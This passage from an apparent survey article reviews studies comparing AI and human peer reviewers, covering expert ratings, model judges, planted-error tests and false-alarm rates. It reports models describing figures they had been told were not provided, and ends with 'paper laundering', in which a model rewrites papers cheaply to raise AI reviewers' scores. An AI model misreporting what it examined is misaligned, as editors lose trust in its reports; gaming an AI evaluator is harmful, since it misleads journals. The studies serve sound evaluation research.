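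The models did less well in the overall verdicts. The scientists judged GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the best human review in 48.6% of their assessments, Claude's in 32.1% and Gemini's in 30.3%. They thought the best human review was better than GPT-5.2's slightly more than half the time.

These judges were not blind, because the rating sheet labelled the AI reviews "AI Reviewer 1", "2" and "3". Even without the labels, the layout would have revealed the source, since each AI criticism came with quotations and a comment on every quotation, while the human criticisms were plain paragraphs. Knowing the source could raise or lower ratings, depending on what a scientist already thought of language models. The layout probably raised the AI reviews' ratings for evidence, since nobody had asked the human reviewers to quote anything.

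Ratings of significance also depend on who is rating. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist rated the same criticisms. The two agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time but on significance only 59.9% of the time, and GPT-5.2's lead depends on the significance ratings. Random disagreement could not create a 12-point lead, but the lead could come from a preference that many of the scientists shared.

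*Nature* and its sister journals went on to publish all 82 papers. The ratings therefore show how well AI reviewers criticise papers good enough to pass review, but not whether they would keep a bad paper from being published.

### The limit of five criticisms

Kim, Yoon and colleagues describe their agents' limit of five criticisms as a stricter bar for the AI, since the human reviewers had no limit and one of them made 72 points. This is true for coverage, because a reviewer with five points cannot match one with nine. But the fully positive rate is a share of the points made, and a reviewer can raise it by submitting only its best five. Human reviewers also list typos, small queries and suggestions, which lower their average. The team averaged its results by paper, which stops one very long review from dominating but does not correct for these differences.

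GPT-5.2's criticisms received a higher share of fully positive ratings, but the best human reviewers' criticisms received more in total, with 544 out of 1,139 ratings compared with 259 out of 442. (Both totals count a criticism twice if two scientists rated it.) An author would have got about twice as many good points from the best human reviewer as from GPT-5.2, but also about three times as many weak ones. This may be why the scientists' overall verdicts favoured the human more than the percentages did.

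The evidence on raising the limit is mixed. GPT-5.4 lost no accuracy when the team raised its limit to fifteen points. But Claude Opus 4.7 had a fully positive rate of 71% in the team's system, with the limit of five, and 58% in OpenAIReview, a separate tool that made 18.6 points per paper. The two tools differ in other ways, and an automated judge produced all of these figures. A cleaner test would ask the human reviewers for their five most important points too.

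Fichtl and colleagues found that their AI reviews covered more of the concerns human reviewers had raised than a single human reviewer did, but this advantage largely disappeared once they controlled for review length.

### How often reviewers repeat each other

To measure overlap, Kim, Yoon and colleagues paired every criticism in one review with every criticism in the other reviews of the same paper. They called a pair similar if both criticisms made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. About 21% of the pairs from two different AI reviewers were similar, compared with about 3% of the pairs from two human reviewers and 5% of the pairs from one AI and one human reviewer.

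These numbers are shares of pairs of points, so they depend on how long the reviews are. People often misquote them as the share of points that reviewers have in common. Two reviewers who make four points each and agree completely have 4 similar pairs out of 16, or 25%. Two who make nine points each and agree completely have 9 out of 81, or 11%. Short AI reviews would therefore show more overlap than long human ones even if models and people were equally likely to agree. Multiplying each share by the average number of points in a review roughly corrects for this. After the correction, a criticism in one AI review had about 0.9 counterparts in another AI review, and a human criticism had about 0.3 in another human's. This reduces the gap from sixfold to threefold, which is still large.

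The human figure is also less certain than it looks, because it depends heavily on a statistical correction. GPT-5.4 sorted the 65,704 pairs, and in a test on pairs the team had labelled by hand, it wrongly called 3.2% of the dissimilar ones similar. That error rate is about as high as the human overlap.

Despite the repetition, AI reviewers add something to a human panel, since about 26% of their criticisms did not appear in any human review of the paper. The scientists judged 81.8% of these correct, close to the 84.4% for points that a human had also raised, though they rated fewer of them highly significant (57.6% against 63.5%). Including one model in a human panel also barely reduced the variety of its criticisms, because a model and a human overlapped about as much as two humans did.

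### Sixteen recurring weaknesses

The scientists could add comments in their own words, and 392 of these named a specific strength or weakness of the AI reviewers. Kim, Yoon and colleagues sorted the 260 complaints into 16 types:

| Complaint about the AI reviewer | Comments |
|---|---|
| It ignores what is normal practice in the field | 54 |
| It is too harsh, or asks for work outside the paper's scope | 46 |
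| It reports something missing that the paper contains | 37 |
| The three AI reviewers repeat one another | 28 |
| It is vague or long-winded and makes no clear request | 24 |
| It cites evidence that appeared after the manuscript | 9 |
| Ten other types | 62 |

GPT-5.2's review of a particle physics paper from CERN, the European laboratory, shows how the most common fault arises. The review criticized the paper because outsiders could not reproduce the analysis without the parameters of the statistical fit or a machine-readable version of the model, neither of which was published. The scientist who rated this criticism agreed that the paper lacked these details, but explained that collaborations at CERN keep them internally and that nobody expects authors to release them. The criticism would have been reasonable in many other fields. The custom may be a bad one, but one research team cannot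 change the publishing customs of a whole laboratory, and an editor who accepted the criticism might delay a sound paper.

Complaints about later evidence are rare, but they suggest that the models sometimes used knowledge the human reviewers could not have had, which would make the models look more perceptive than they were.

Most of the 132 favourable comments were about tedious work. The scientists praised the AI reviewers for checking statistics and methods (45 comments), reading the authors' code (28), technical depth (27) and spotting contradictions between sections (15). In a paper on modelling electrons with neural networks, GPT-5.2 compared an equation with the code and found that readers could not tell which version of the method the authors had run. The scientist who rated that point was impressed and admitted that they don't usually check code because it takes so long.

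Kim, Yoon and colleagues say that humans do not share the 16 weaknesses, but they sorted only the comments about AI reviewers, so they have no matching count for people. Human reviewers plainly have some of these faults too, since ARR has to warn them against demanding unnecessary experiments.

### Claude Opus 4.8 against paid experts

Five months later, King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, reported a much more lopsided result. They work at Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science, which runs rapidPeer, a service that reviews academics' drafts before they submit them to a journal. rapidPeer pays its reviewers well, hides the authors' names and asks for at least a page and a half of constructive comments on the whole paper. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality. These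 human reviews were probably far better than those most journals receive.

The experiment used all 124 eligible submissions from 2019 to 2026, which had 134 human reviews. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice. In the "matched" condition it received the manuscript and rapidPeer's instructions to reviewers, with no tools. In the "tuned" condition it received a prompt written for the model and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review.

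GPT-5.5 then compared the human and AI reviews. It first decided which of seven areas applied to the paper, so that a lack of figures, for example, wouldn't lower the scores. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) lists the areas as theory, methods, weaknesses, framing, communication, figures and tables, and sources. GPT-5.5 ranked each pair of reviews overall and in each area, and scored each review from 0 to 10. It saw every pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times.

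Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that GPT-5.5, shown only the reviews, preferred the AI review in every pair. When King and Worthington repeated the comparison and also gave the judge the manuscript, the AI review won at least 132 of the 134 pairs and the human review won none. The AI reviews contained no invented sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human reviews' rate.

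Three former editors of leading journals also compared ten pairs each, without knowing that a model had written one review in each pair. They chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements. This is the strongest evidence in the experiment because it doesn't use a model to judge the reviews, but the sample is small. Even if all 30 judgements were independent, the editors' true rate of preferring the AI review could lie between about 70% and 95%. Judgements by the same editor are not independent, so the real uncertainty is greater.

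The lower error rate seems to contradict Kim, Yoon and colleagues, who found that models made more mistakes than the best human reviewers. The newer model probably explains some of the difference, but the teams also counted different things. King and Worthington checked the reviews' claims against the manuscript, which catches misreadings but not misjudgments of the field. GPT-5.2's complaint about the CERN paper described the manuscript accurately, so it would have passed such a check, and it took a particle physicist to see what was wrong with it.

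Critics examined the paper and its appendix within days. *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) collects their main objections. The reviewed papers were almost all quantitative, although King and Worthington describe a wider range that includes purely qualitative work. A model generated the dimensions on which the judge compared the reviews, and nobody measured how well these would agree with human-made dimensions. The editors may not have been experts in the papers' fields. Erz nevertheless thinks that King and Worthington's work was careful on the whole, and accepts that language models review papers very well.

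All of the human reviews came from one service, which told reviewers not to concentrate on whether a paper suited a particular journal. The results therefore concern feedback to authors. King and Worthington propose ways for journals to use AI reviews, but they did not test whether these reviews lead to better publication decisions or whether authors who followed the AI's advice improved their papers.

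### When the judge is a model

Several teams have used a language model as the judge, since it is inexpensive and can rate many reviews. King and Worthington warn that models may rate text written by other models more highly, and that they may give high marks to a fluent review that is generic or has little to do with the paper.

They tested whether the judge, GPT-5.5, was simply rewarding long reviews or a familiar style. They chose a judge from a different company than the AI reviewer, rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, and compared only reviews of similar length. The AI reviews still came out ahead, so neither explanation is likely.

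The checks do less to rule out a shared preference for certain criticisms. If language models tend to criticise the same things, GPT-5.5 will rate Claude's points highly partly because it would have made them itself, and rewriting the human review doesn't fix this because its points stay the same. There is good reason to suspect this, since different companies' models repeated one another's criticisms in the *Nature* papers, and GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave ICLR papers scores that agreed with each other far more than with people's. Using another company's model as the judge may not help much if the companies train on largely the same text.

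Kim, Yoon and colleagues supply a rough measure of the problem. They built an automated judge to apply the scientists' three questions, so that later models could be tested cheaply. The same three models fared very differently under the two kinds of judge:

| Model | Fully positive, 45 scientists | Fully positive, automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.0% | 88.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.1% | 75.5% |
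| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 50.2% | 53.4% |

The comparison is not exact, because the automated test used 78 of the papers and a later version of the agent software. But the automated judge rated GPT-5.2 much more favorably than the scientists did, and Gemini only slightly more favorably. Because the bias differed between the models, GPT-5.2's lead over Gemini grew from 10 points to 36.

The team had tested candidate judges beforehand and found that they agreed with the scientists about as often as two scientists agreed with each other. On correctness, the best judge matched a scientist 87.9% of the time, compared with 85.8% for two scientists. This is a weak test because the scientists called between 83% and 94% of each reviewer's criticisms correct, so a judge that called everything correct would have done about as well. Kim, Yoon and colleagues also found that one type of failure by the automated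 judge was leniency towards technically detailed criticisms, which are what these agents produce.

In King and Worthington's experiment, the model chose the AI reviews more often than the editors did (100% against 87%). This gap is in the same direction, though with 30 human judgements it could be chance. Bias in the model judge cannot explain why the editors chose the AI reviews so often, but it does make the near-perfect win rate a poor guide to how much better those reviews were.

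### Three studies of medical journals and one of a conference series

*AI as a peer reviewer* (Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2026) is the best-blinded of the smaller comparisons. It compared 77 human reviews with 41 AI reviews of 40 manuscripts that a cardiology journal had already handled, 20 accepted and 20 rejected. The AI reviews came from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini in "deep research" mode, in which a chatbot searches the web at length before answering. The paper does not give model versions or separate results for each chatbot. Two investigators rewrote all 118 reviews into one template, removing the headings and numbered lists that reveal a chatbot's writing, and two editors then rated the reviews without knowing their origin.

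The AI reviews averaged 13.2 points out of 14 and the human ones 11.4. Zancanaro and colleagues report that the AI reviews scored significantly higher on five of seven criteria: focus, balance, suggestions, precision and clarity of recommendation. Their table shows a sixth significant difference, in understanding of the manuscript, but neither this difference nor the one in clarity of recommendation would remain significant after a strict correction for testing seven criteria. Each criterion was scored only from 0 to 2, and the AI reviews were near the top on nearly all of them, so the scale could not separate a good review from an excellent one.

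This study also compared recommendations with the journal's decisions, which King and Worthington did not. The AI reviews matched the decision on 27 of 40 papers (67.5%). The majority of the human reviewers matched it on 23 of 32 (71.9%), after the team set aside papers with a tied vote. Zancanaro and colleagues conclude that the AI was "non-inferior", but with so few papers, it could plausibly be anywhere from 25 percentage points worse to 15 better. The comparison is biased toward the human reviewers, because their reviews had already influenced the decisions. It may also favor the AI, because all 40 papers have since been published and a chatbot that searched the web might have found out where.

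BMJ Group, which publishes *The BMJ* and other medical journals, is running a larger comparison with older models. In *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, Alahdab, Franco and colleagues gave the same prompt to GPT-4o, o3, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They plan to cover 200 submissions, but their preliminary results cover five. One experienced editor rated the 25 AI reviews and 10 human reviews with the Review Quality Instrument, a standard set of eight questions answered on a scale from 1 to 5. Alahdab, Franco and colleagues do not mention hiding from the editor which reviews came from models.

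| Question | AI reviews | Human reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Identified strengths and weaknesses | 4.12 | 2.70 |
| Useful comments on writing, organisation, tables and figures | 3.72 | 1.80 |
| Constructive | 4.00 | 3.00 |

The models did better than the humans on these three questions, but by the team's account they "matched or exceeded" the humans only on "a few key dimensions". Five submissions and one editor are too few to settle much. The 25 AI reviews are also five versions of each of five reviews, so they carry less information than 25 separate reviews.

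Human reviewers did better than AI in two other comparisons. Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok (*Postgraduate Medical Journal*) compared ChatGPT with the human reviewers of 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, and found more detailed and more varied points in the human reviews. They concluded that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight, critical judgement and a sense of context. In *Can AI Replace Human Peer Reviewers?*, Pichappan and Pichappan had five experts use 12 criteria to rate 141 reviews of 62 manuscripts from a computing conference series. The AI reviews came from ChatGPT 3.5, Perplexity AI, Qwen-3 Max and DeepSeek. Human reviews averaged 3.98 and AI reviews 3.15, and the human reviews were particularly strong on methods and on relating the work to the existing literature.

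### Why the results differ

| Study | AI reviewers | Basis of the comparison | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim, Yoon and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro | 45 scientists, not blind | GPT-5.2 on share of good points, best human on correctness |
| King and Worthington | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5, and three blind editors | AI |
| Zancanaro and colleagues | Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini | Two blind editors | AI on quality, neither on decisions |
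| Alahdab and colleagues | Five models from GPT-4o to o3 | One editor | AI on three of eight questions |
| Rajakumar and colleagues | ChatGPT | Detail and variety of points | Humans |
| Pichappan and Pichappan | ChatGPT 3.5 and three others | Five experts | Humans |

Newer models explain part of the pattern, since ChatGPT 3.5, which dates from 2022, should not be expected to review as well as Claude Opus 4.8. But model generation cannot explain all of it, because the older models in BMJ Group's comparison still beat human reviewers on some questions. Newer versions also don't always do better. On Kim, Yoon and colleagues' automated test, Gemini 3.0 Pro raised 38% of the best human criticisms, while its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, raised 14%.

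The two results for Claude Opus 4.7 suggest that the system around the model also matters, though less than one might expect. Claude Opus 4.8 had no tools and followed instructions written for people, and it still beat the rapidPeer reviewers.

The quality of the human reviews should matter a great deal. In Kim, Yoon and colleagues' data, the best human reviewers led the worst by 12 points, about as much as GPT-5.2 led the best. Zancanaro and colleagues kept every human review, good or bad, because editors have to work with both. But the AI won most decisively against rapidPeer's reviewers, who were paid and carefully chosen, which is the opposite of what we would expect if weak human reviews explained its success. The instructions may be part of the reason, since rapidPeer asks for thorough, helpful comments on everything, and a model can supply those without tiring.

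Judges who know the field can catch criticisms that sound right but are wrong. The scientists in Kim, Yoon and colleagues' study caught many, but they knew which reviews were written by AI. King and Worthington's editors did not know, but may have lacked the expertise. The cardiology editors come closest to being both expert and blinded, and they too preferred the AI reviews, though on a coarse scale and for only 40 papers.

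These studies conflict partly because they asked different questions. Most asked which of two reviews was better, while Rajakumar and colleagues asked who raised the more varied points. A model can win every head-to-head comparison and still raise less varied points. Both things happened with the *Nature* papers. GPT-5.2 had the highest share of good criticisms of any reviewer. The three models together commented on 83% of the parts of a paper that the human reviewers had criticised, but made fewer than half of the same criticisms.

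## Tests with planted errors

Agreement scores and expert ratings both measure an AI review against somebody's opinion of the paper. Planting an error removes most of that dependence, because the researchers already know what is wrong. They take a paper that has passed peer review, change one thing in it, give the altered version to an AI reviewer, and check whether the review names the fault. In one example from *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026), the edit raises a speed-up claimed early in a paper from 2.25 times to 2.5 times but leaves the figure in the results at 2.25. A reviewer detects the error by pointing out the mismatch, and the detection rate is the share of planted errors that a reviewer detects.

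Tests with planted errors come closer to quality control than measures of agreement with human reviewers do. A model that finds a broken proof that three human reviewers overlooked loses points for agreement, but a planted-error test credits it for finding the error. However, a reviewer who objected to every sentence would find every planted error, so a detection rate needs to be accompanied by a false alarm rate, which most studies don't report.

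Planted errors can be easier to find than real ones. Authors who make a genuine mistake usually believe it and write the rest of the paper to fit, whereas a planted error often contradicts the rest of the paper because only one passage was edited. Language models also write most of the edits, which may not fit the surrounding text. When Teo and colleagues had people rate 50 of the team's edits, 34% did not follow smoothly from the neighbouring sentences, though only 8% sounded obviously machine-written.

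Planted errors can also be harder to catch. Some are too trivial for a sensible reviewer to mention, and others can't be detected from the rest of the paper. Alharbi dealt with the second problem by leaving the evidence that contradicted each edit in the paper. A reviewer with room for only a few points may also use them on the paper's original faults, which the test doesn't credit.

### The AAAI-26 system and SPECS

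Biswas and colleagues tested the AAAI-26 review system with a benchmark called SPECS, after the initials of the five aspects the system examines. They took papers from the AAAI-25 proceedings whose LaTeX source was public and had a language model write edits that each introduced an error in one aspect. Software kept an edit only if the passage to be replaced matched the source file and the altered paper still compiled. The AAAI-26 system and a language model given a single prompt each reviewed all 783 altered papers, and a judge model decided whether each review explicitly identified the planted error.

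| Type of error | Altered papers | One prompt | AAAI-26 system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35.3% | 67.3% |
| Presentation | 173 | 41.6% | 56.6% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 51.6% | 75.5% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61.1% | 76.4% |
| Significance | 154 | 26.0% | 44.8% |
| All | 783 | 42.9% | 63.9% |

The system found 500 of the errors and the single prompt found 336. Both did best on correctness and evaluations, where a reviewer can check a claim against an equation or a table, and worst on significance, where the reviewer has to know other work. When the system merged its stages' findings into a finished review, the number of significance errors caught fell from 82 to 69.

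The test suits the system, since the same team chose the same five categories for both. The significance stage could also search the web, so it could have found the original paper and spotted the edit by comparing the two versions. Teo and colleagues acknowledge this loophole in their own benchmark. SPECS also does not count false alarms, so we cannot tell how many came with the 164 extra catches.

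### Differences between models

In October 2026, Hamroun's *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* tested four current models, two proprietary and two open-weight, on 200 articles published that year. The articles came from 20 general-science, life-science and medical journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. The models recommended major revision or rejection in 605 of 800 reviews (75.6%). The rate ranged from 17.5% for one model to 100% for another.

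Hamroun then planted one methodological or statistical flaw, suited to the field, in each article. The best model found the flaw in 121 articles (60.5%) and the worst in 34 (17.0%).

The harsh recommendations could still be right, because a journal can publish a paper that needed more work. But a reviewer who recommends major changes to every article doesn't help an editor tell them apart. By contrast, most models gave ICLR papers inflated scores, so a model's severity probably depends on the review form and the instructions as well as on the paper.

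In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues tested newer models by planting 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning preprints, all posted after the models' training data ended. The errors concerned citations, numbers, mathematics or general matters such as a contradiction between abstract and text, and ranged from subtle to blatant. Each model reviewed the papers with a one-sentence prompt asking for a referee report and, separately, with a 978-line prompt explaining what to check and how.

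| Model | Astrophysics, one sentence | Astrophysics, long prompt | Machine learning, one sentence | Machine learning, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

With the short prompt, the best and worst models were about 50 points apart. The long prompt helped the weaker models most. A venue that uses a short prompt could therefore catch most planted errors or almost none, depending on the model.

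Instructions mattered even more for an agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran on Opus 4.7 with Python and access to preprints. Given the one-sentence prompt, it read the paper and replied without using its tools. It caught 28.8% of the errors in astrophysics and 34.4% in machine learning, fewer than the same model caught in a single call. Given the long prompt, it wrote and ran 21 scripts to check the astrophysics papers, and its detection rates rose to 61.0% in astrophysics and 73.3% in machine learning.

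Zubeldia and colleagues also tested their own system, Skepthical, which combines models from three companies with algebra software and code. It caught 70.6% of the astrophysics errors and 76.7% of the machine learning errors. GPT-5.5 with a more concise version of the instructions caught 68.9% and 76.1%. Skepthical therefore had no clear advantage in total detection over a single strong model with good instructions.

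Small trained models found very few of the planted errors. OpenReviewer found 1.1% in astrophysics and 1.7% in machine learning, the field it was trained on. A 14-billion-parameter detector from *PaperAudit-Bench* (Tu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found 2.3% and 2.8% respectively, although that paper had reported competitive detection by compact models on its own set of planted errors. Skill at detecting one set of planted errors may not carry over to another.

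ProReviewer, also a small trained model, did better on a different test. Fang and colleagues ran it on 115 papers with one planted error each, and it found 27% of the errors. Three other designs, running on a model about fifty times larger, found 15% to 21%.

### Errors that models miss

Models find errors more often when the errors directly affect a paper's main claims. Teo and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to map each of 257 conference papers as a network linking evidence, methods and minor details to the main claims. They then planted 1,164 contradictions at different distances from a main claim. Their own system, running on Claude Sonnet 4, wrote four reviews of each paper, and a contradiction counted as caught if any of the four identified it. The system caught more than 70% of the contradictions that directly affected a main claim. The best existing system, which also wrote several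 reviews per paper, caught about a quarter as many. Part of this lead came from the underlying model, since one of the existing systems improved considerably when the team switched it from GPT to Claude.

Every system detected errors less often as they moved from the main result towards the details. This is better for quality control than the reverse, because missing an error in a detail does less harm than missing a contradiction in the main result.

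Alharbi's audit, from August 2026, tested two older open-weight models that can read images, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, on 145 errors planted in 55 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. With an ordinary reviewing prompt, they caught 12.1% of the errors. Neither model detected any reversed trends, such as a sentence saying that accuracy falls with depth in a paper whose tables show it rising. Pixtral-Large caught about 70% of the invalid statistical claims, such as a "significant" improvement with a p-value of 0.08, which a reader can reject without checking the rest of the paper.

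In half of the runs, the models received only the paper's text, and the review form told them to write that the figures were not assessable. Half of these reviews described figures anyway. This matters to an editor because a remark about a figure looks like evidence that the reviewer studied the paper.

When the models were given the papers' figures, Qwen's detection rate fell from 11% to 6% and Pixtral-Large's from 18% to 14%, while both models' scores for the papers rose. Neither model reliably checked false descriptions against the figures.

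In the audit, Pixtral-Large proposed the errors, reviewed the papers and judged the reviews. Its verdicts matched a human check in 92.1% of 63 cases, so the judging was probably sound, but the model may have found the errors more easily because it had proposed them. GPT-5.5's results suggest that models now catch contradictions within the text much more easily. They are weaker evidence about figures, which Zubeldia and colleagues did not test as a separate category.

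Review systems still miss many citations that misdescribe the cited paper. In astrophysics, Skepthical caught 46.7% of these errors because it has to fetch and read the cited papers, while no other system caught more than 26.7%. Claude Code could have fetched the papers but never did. In machine learning, three of the systems that don't have to fetch cited papers caught 58–60% of these errors, apparently because the models had already learned the literature.

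Models are worst at noticing missing information. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by altering text and some by deleting it. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all deletions. Litvak had removed from one paper the statements that the study was preregistered and that the authors had reported all their measures, and no system flagged their absence. Without those statements, a reader cannot rule out that the authors ran many analyses and published the ones that worked.

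### Asking for a review or for a list of errors

A language model catches more errors when asked only to look for them than when asked for a general review, which also requires it to attend to other things. Liu and Shah (2023) found in *ReviewerGPT?* that GPT-4 struggled to find planted errors in 13 short papers when asked to review them, but did better when asked to find errors. In Alharbi's audit, an instruction to check the abstract against the results and the text against the figures raised detection from 12.1% to 22.2%.

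*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 713 planted errors, each of which invalidates a key claim in a paper accepted at ICML 2025. Instead of writing a review, a model ranked the passages most likely to contain a serious error, and it was scored on whether the right passage was among its first three or first ten.

| Model | Found in three guesses | Found in ten guesses |
|---|---|---|
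| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.8% |

GPT-5 doubled its score by guessing more, but someone using it to screen papers would have had to read ten suspect passages per paper to find the fatal error in two out of five papers. These models date from 2025, and GPT-5.5's later results on other errors suggest that scores would now be higher.

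Litvak's results show the same trade-off. GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors with 512 comments on the ten papers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 42 with 203. Pooling the systems raised the total to 93 errors, but the eleven systems in the ranking wrote 3,641 comments, about 364 per paper, many of them presumably repeats. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors, so the gain came from combining different systems.

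Some commercial tools give only their five to ten most important comments. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* that these tools score poorly on planted errors, but suggest that detection rates may understate the tools' value. Reviewer3, for example, caught 10.0% of planted reasoning errors and 35.4% of experimental ones. An author with a week to reply might still prefer its short list.

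### Human reviewers on similar tests

Human reviewers miss most planted errors too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises several trials in which reviewers received manuscripts containing major errors. In one, 203 reviewers found about a third of the ten errors, and 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 of nine errors, and short training courses helped only modestly. Kim, Deng and colleagues report that only one of 79 human reviews at a major machine learning conference identified a planted flaw.

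These rates are not directly comparable with GPT-5.5's higher ones because the tests differ. A reviewer who has found three of a manuscript's ten fatal errors has enough to reject it and little reason to keep looking. The models were mostly tested on papers with one to four errors, and saving time was not a concern.

A fairer comparison gives people and models the same papers. Brian and colleagues did this in October 2026 with errors planted in clinical trials, and *Is AI review better than human review?* (Li, 2026) discusses their study. The models found more of the errors than the people did, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached 99%, according to *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026) in the Russian science magazine N + 1. A rate that high may partly reflect easy errors. The models caught Litvak's first set so easily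 that it could not distinguish between them, and Litvak had to write subtler ones.

Li, who has received and read many reviews in the life sciences, accepts that AI is good at spotting errors but objects that the exercise has little in common with ordinary review in that field. This is a fair point about reviewing as a whole, but a weaker objection to using models only to find errors, which people evidently do badly.

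### Errors that made authors withdraw a paper

Real errors would make a better test than planted ones if researchers could collect enough of them with reliable labels. Retracted papers are one source, but they are rare. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* puts retractions at about four in every 10,000 published papers in 2018 and about twenty in 2022. Some retractions also result from invented data, which a reviewer may be unable to detect from the text.

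Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, used a set of preprints that their authors had withdrawn, along with the authors' comments on what was wrong. When Teo and colleagues ran their system on this set, it found the stated problem in 16.1% of papers, or 26.1% if similar complaints counted. Three other systems scored 5.2% to 18.5% on the looser measure.

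This is far below the 70% that the same system achieved on planted contradictions of a main claim, and it is the best evidence that tests with planted errors overstate how well AI reviewers find real errors. But the gap may be partly due to the papers, because most of the withdrawn preprints are in theoretical mathematics and physics, while the system was designed for machine learning papers.

The labels are also poor. One author's comment said only that Lemma 9 was flawed, and the strict judge marked the system's review as a miss even though it said the correctness of Lemma 9 was not convincingly established. Xi and colleagues chose to plant errors because of such labels and because withdrawn preprints may never have been peer reviewed and can contain other, unlisted errors.

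### Counting the false alarms

Zubeldia and colleagues are among the few who measured false alarms directly. Each system also reviewed an unaltered copy of every paper. The team extracted the definite accusations from those reviews and checked them with code, algebra software, the cited papers or a panel of models. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the accusations were clearly false. Across the leading systems, 30% of accusations about mathematics were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of accusations about general issues.

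Even if only a small share of accusations are false, they can affect many papers, because AI reviewers make many accusations. In machine learning, GPT-5.5 with the long prompt made 69 accusations about 15 papers. Nine were false, so between one and nine of the papers received a false accusation. Skepthical made three false accusations in astrophysics and four in machine learning, so at most 20% of the astrophysics papers and 27% of the machine learning papers received one.

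An editor needs to know how often an alarm is right. Let $p$ be the share of manuscripts with a serious flaw, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the share of sound manuscripts that draw a false alarm. Then

$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

Suppose a journal receives 1,000 manuscripts, 100 of them flawed, and screens them with Hamroun's best model, which has a detection rate of 60.5%. If the model also flags 20% of the sound papers, it flags about 60 flawed papers and 180 sound ones, so a quarter of the flagged papers are flawed. It misses the other 40 or so flawed papers.

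The worst model has a detection rate of 17%, and only 17 of its 197 alarms are correct, or about one in twelve. Choosing papers at random would do better, because one in ten is flawed. Whenever the detection rate is lower than the false alarm rate, an alarm is slight evidence that the paper is sound.

| Detection rate | Sound papers with a false alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
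|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.0% | 20% | 17 | 180 | 9% |
| 60.5% | 20% | 60 | 180 | 25% |
| 81.1% | 20% | 81 | 180 | 31% |
| 60.5% | 5% | 60 | 45 | 57% |

Raising the detection rate to 81.1%, GPT-5.5's best, only slightly increases the share of flags that are correct, whereas cutting the false alarm rate to 5% more than doubles it. Sound papers outnumber flawed ones nine to one in this example, so the false alarm rate applies to far more papers than the detection rate does. Most developers of planted-error tests have nevertheless concentrated on detection.

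The share of alarms that are right also depends heavily on how many manuscripts are flawed, which nobody knows. The 2022 retraction rate, about 0.2%, is surely too low an estimate. If it were accurate, fewer than one alarm in 150 would be right. At the high end, an AI agent that tried to reproduce calculations from 111 published papers in computational physics raised substantive concerns about two fifths of the papers. If 40% of manuscripts were flawed, two alarms in three would be right.

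Whether one correct alarm in four is good enough depends on how long each alarm takes to check. An editor can confirm in a minute that an abstract and a table give different numbers. Checking a claim that a derivation fails may take an expert an afternoon, and the models' alarms were most often false in mathematics.

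## Gaming, bias and sameness in AI reviews

In the studies described so far, authors wrote their papers for human readers. An author who expects an AI reviewer can write for the model instead. If a few models write many of the reviews, anything that influences one of them can affect thousands of papers.

### Rewriting a paper for the model

Baumann and colleagues tested a cheap way of doing this on their sample of 60 ICLR 2026 papers. An AI reviewer first reviewed each paper. GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.4 then used the review and the paper's source text to rewrite the paper for a higher score. Nobody ran new experiments or checked the rewritten papers, and each rewrite cost about 25 cents. They call this "paper laundering". Across 24 combinations of four sets of instructions, two rewriting models and three reviewing models (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5), the AI scores rose by an average of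 0.45 on the ten-point scale. The rise was statistically significant in nearly every combination. It was larger with the GPT reviewers than with Claude, perhaps because models tend to favour text from their own family.

This gain is small for a single paper. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 review the same ten papers ten times each, ratings of the same paper had a standard deviation of about 0.5, so an author could gain as much from a lucky run. But random variation lowers scores as often as it raises them, while rewriting raised many more scores than it lowered with all three reviewing models.

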